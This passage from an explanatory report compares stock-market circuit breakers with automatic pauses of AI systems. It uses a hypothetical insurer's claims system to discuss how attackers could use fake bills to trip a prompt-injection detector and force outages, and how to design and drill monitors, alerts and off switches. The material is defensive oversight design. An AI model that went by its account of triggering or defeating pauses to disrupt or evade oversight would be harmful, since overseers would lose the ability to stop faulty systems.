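OpenAI paused more of its work in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical level of hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI restarted work gradually, restoring a more limited way of running code and assessing each workload before letting it resume. Many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments.

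The insurer could restart in the same way. It could first test the repaired system on old claims, then give it a tenth of new claims, and finally let it issue payments again.

### Automatic halts on stock markets

Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses, which they call circuit breakers, for much longer. The US introduced market-wide ones in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%.

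The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, reviews the American halts. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's markets regulator, studies European halts and describes China's. The table summarises both accounts.

| Halt | What stopped | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
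| US, October 27, 1997 | Trading for 30 minutes, then for the rest of the day | The Dow Jones index fell 350 points, then 550 | Exchanges decided that the triggers were too low |
| China, January 4 and 7, 2016 | Trading for 15 minutes, then for the rest of the day | The main index fell 5%, then 7% | The regulator suspended the rule on January 7 |
| EU, April to December 2016 | Single stocks and funds, 8,896 times | A price left its permitted range | Prices became less volatile, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened |
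| US, March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020 | All share trading for 15 minutes each time | The S&P 500 fell 7% | Volatility subsided after trading resumed |

The Working Group concluded that the 2020 halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had a stake in that conclusion, and extreme volatility often subsides without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison designed to separate the effect of the halts from other changes. It found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but so did purchases of the hardest-hit stocks. It concluded that, on balance, the halts helped stabilise the market.

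A circuit breaker might also cause the panic it is meant to stop, because traders may rush to sell before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found the effect in a mathematical model. Prices in the model became much more volatile near the trigger, and the researchers reported that market data supported it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that China's trading halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility.

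The Working Group saw no magnet effect in March 2020, and neither did the WFE, the stock exchanges' industry body, which found that traders held back just before the halts. In a study described by Guillaumie and colleagues, Brogaard and Roshak compared US stocks that already had individual circuit breakers with stocks that didn't yet have them. They found fewer and milder extreme price movements in the stocks with breakers. The evidence favours some halts, but the effect seems to depend on the market and on where the triggers are set.

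The US took several attempts to find the right trigger for halting trading. The first halt in 1997 followed a fall of 4.54%, and the market had fallen at least that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Exchanges then raised the lowest trigger to 10%. After the market fell about 9% in May 2010 and recovered within minutes without a halt, exchanges lowered the trigger to 7%. The insurer can avoid some of this trial and error by checking how often a proposed trigger would have fired over the past year.

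Halting one system can also disrupt others. On August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the New York Stock Exchange's safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half the stocks held by exchange-traded funds. Without those stocks' prices, the funds' own prices fell rapidly and set off 1,278 more halts. If the insurer paused its claims system, its fraud detector might similarly stop receiving data and raise an alert.

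The 2020 halts also show how much delay a human step can add. The share exchanges stopped trading automatically, but the futures exchange CME waited for staff to hear the announcement on a conference call. Although the call was already open each time, CME stopped about a minute later than the others, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The insurer's operator took much longer, spending 25 minutes understanding her alert. CME's staff were faster largely because they had a fixed rule and knew a halt was likely. The insurer could likewise prepare its operator by sending an early warning at a lower threshold.

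Even so, a market halt works differently from a pause in an AI system. During a halt, traders can reconsider what shares are worth, so trading can sensibly resume after 15 minutes. The insurer's faulty update would make the same mistakes after 15 minutes as before, so the pause should end only when someone has fixed the fault or shown that there isn't one.

### Attackers who want a pause

An automatic pause gives an attacker a new way to cause an outage. Suppose the insurer pauses its system for an hour whenever the prompt-injection detector fires. Anyone can then stop 4,167 claims by submitting one fake repair bill, and three such bills spread over a day would cost the insurer $30,000. The attacker might demand money to stop, want a hurried adjuster to read his own claim, or hope the insurer will tire of the pauses and disable them.

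It is best to pause as little as possible. A suspicious bill justifies holding the claim it belongs to, and many suspicious bills from one website justify closing that site's upload page. Neither requires stopping claims that arrive by telephone.

A pause of the whole system should depend on something an attacker can't easily change. Similarly, the MWCB Working Group preferred a broad index to the price of a single traded product because a temporary imbalance of orders can move one product's price. The insurer could use the error rate in a random sample of all claims. To push that rate from 2% to 4%, an attacker would need to submit about 87 fake claims an hour that the system accepted and decided wrongly.

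The insurer can also limit repeated pauses. The US rules allow each of the 7% and 13% halts only once a day. After two automatic pauses in a day, the insurer could require a person to approve the next one. It shouldn't switch pauses off altogether, because the attacker could then cause two false ones before beginning the real theft.

### Testing the whole chain

A detector, an alert, an operator and an off switch may each work separately but fail together. The insurer can test them with a drill, in which staff insert a harmless failure and see whether the system stops:

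1. Choose a failure, such as a doubled error rate or a payment above the $10,000 limit.
2. Insert fake claims that produce it, and block their payments and letters.
3. Start the clock at the first wrong decision.
4. Record when the first alert arrives, when the operator decides what to do and when the system stops.
5. Count a miss if no alert arrives or the system is still running at a deadline set beforehand.

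The drill must include a real halt, because a switch that nobody has used may not work. To limit the disruption, the insurer could run 1% of its claims through a separate copy of the system and halt only that copy. Each hour of the drill would delay about 42 customers. Operators shouldn't know the date in advance, since people who expect an alert respond to it faster.

US exchanges test their market-wide halts four times a year. Even preparing for a test can expose a fault, as it did in 2019, when the exchanges discovered that they had different procedures for reopening on the morning after a day-long halt. They had agreed on a common procedure by March 2020, when the market halted four times.

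ISACA's poll suggests that few organisations rehearse stopping an AI system. OpenAI's replay was a partial drill that tested whether the monitor detected misbehaviour, but the published account doesn't include the number of attempts, the time to an alert or the time to a halt. If firms published these figures, outsiders could compare their safeguards.

A perfect record in a small number of drills is weaker evidence than it seems. If the insurer runs 30 drills without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. A system that missed 9.5% of failures would have a 5% chance of passing all 30 drills, since 0.905 multiplied by itself 30 times is 0.05. A convenient approximation for any number of drills without a miss is:

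highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of drills

| Result | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| No misses in 5 drills | 45% |
| No misses in 30 drills | 10% |
| 1 miss in 30 drills | 15% |
| No misses in 59 drills | 5% |
| No misses in 299 drills | 1% |

The approximation is poor for very small numbers, so the table uses exact calculations. Both are valid only if the drills resemble real failures. If the insurer divides 30 drills equally among six kinds of failure, it has only five of each and could still be missing almost half the failures of one kind.

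The recorded times need similar caution. If the slowest of 30 drills took 70 minutes, the next one has about a 3% chance of taking longer, provided nothing has changed. The average would not show that slowest drill, which may be the one that misses the 6 p.m. transfer.

At one drill a month, 30 drills take two and a half years, and the insurer will have replaced much of its software by then. It can test the automatic parts every day by planting a failure and checking only whether the right alert goes out. That would give it 299 tests in about ten months without waking anyone. The monthly drills can then focus on the operator and the switch, with an extra drill after any change to the staff rota, the alert rules or the way the system stops.
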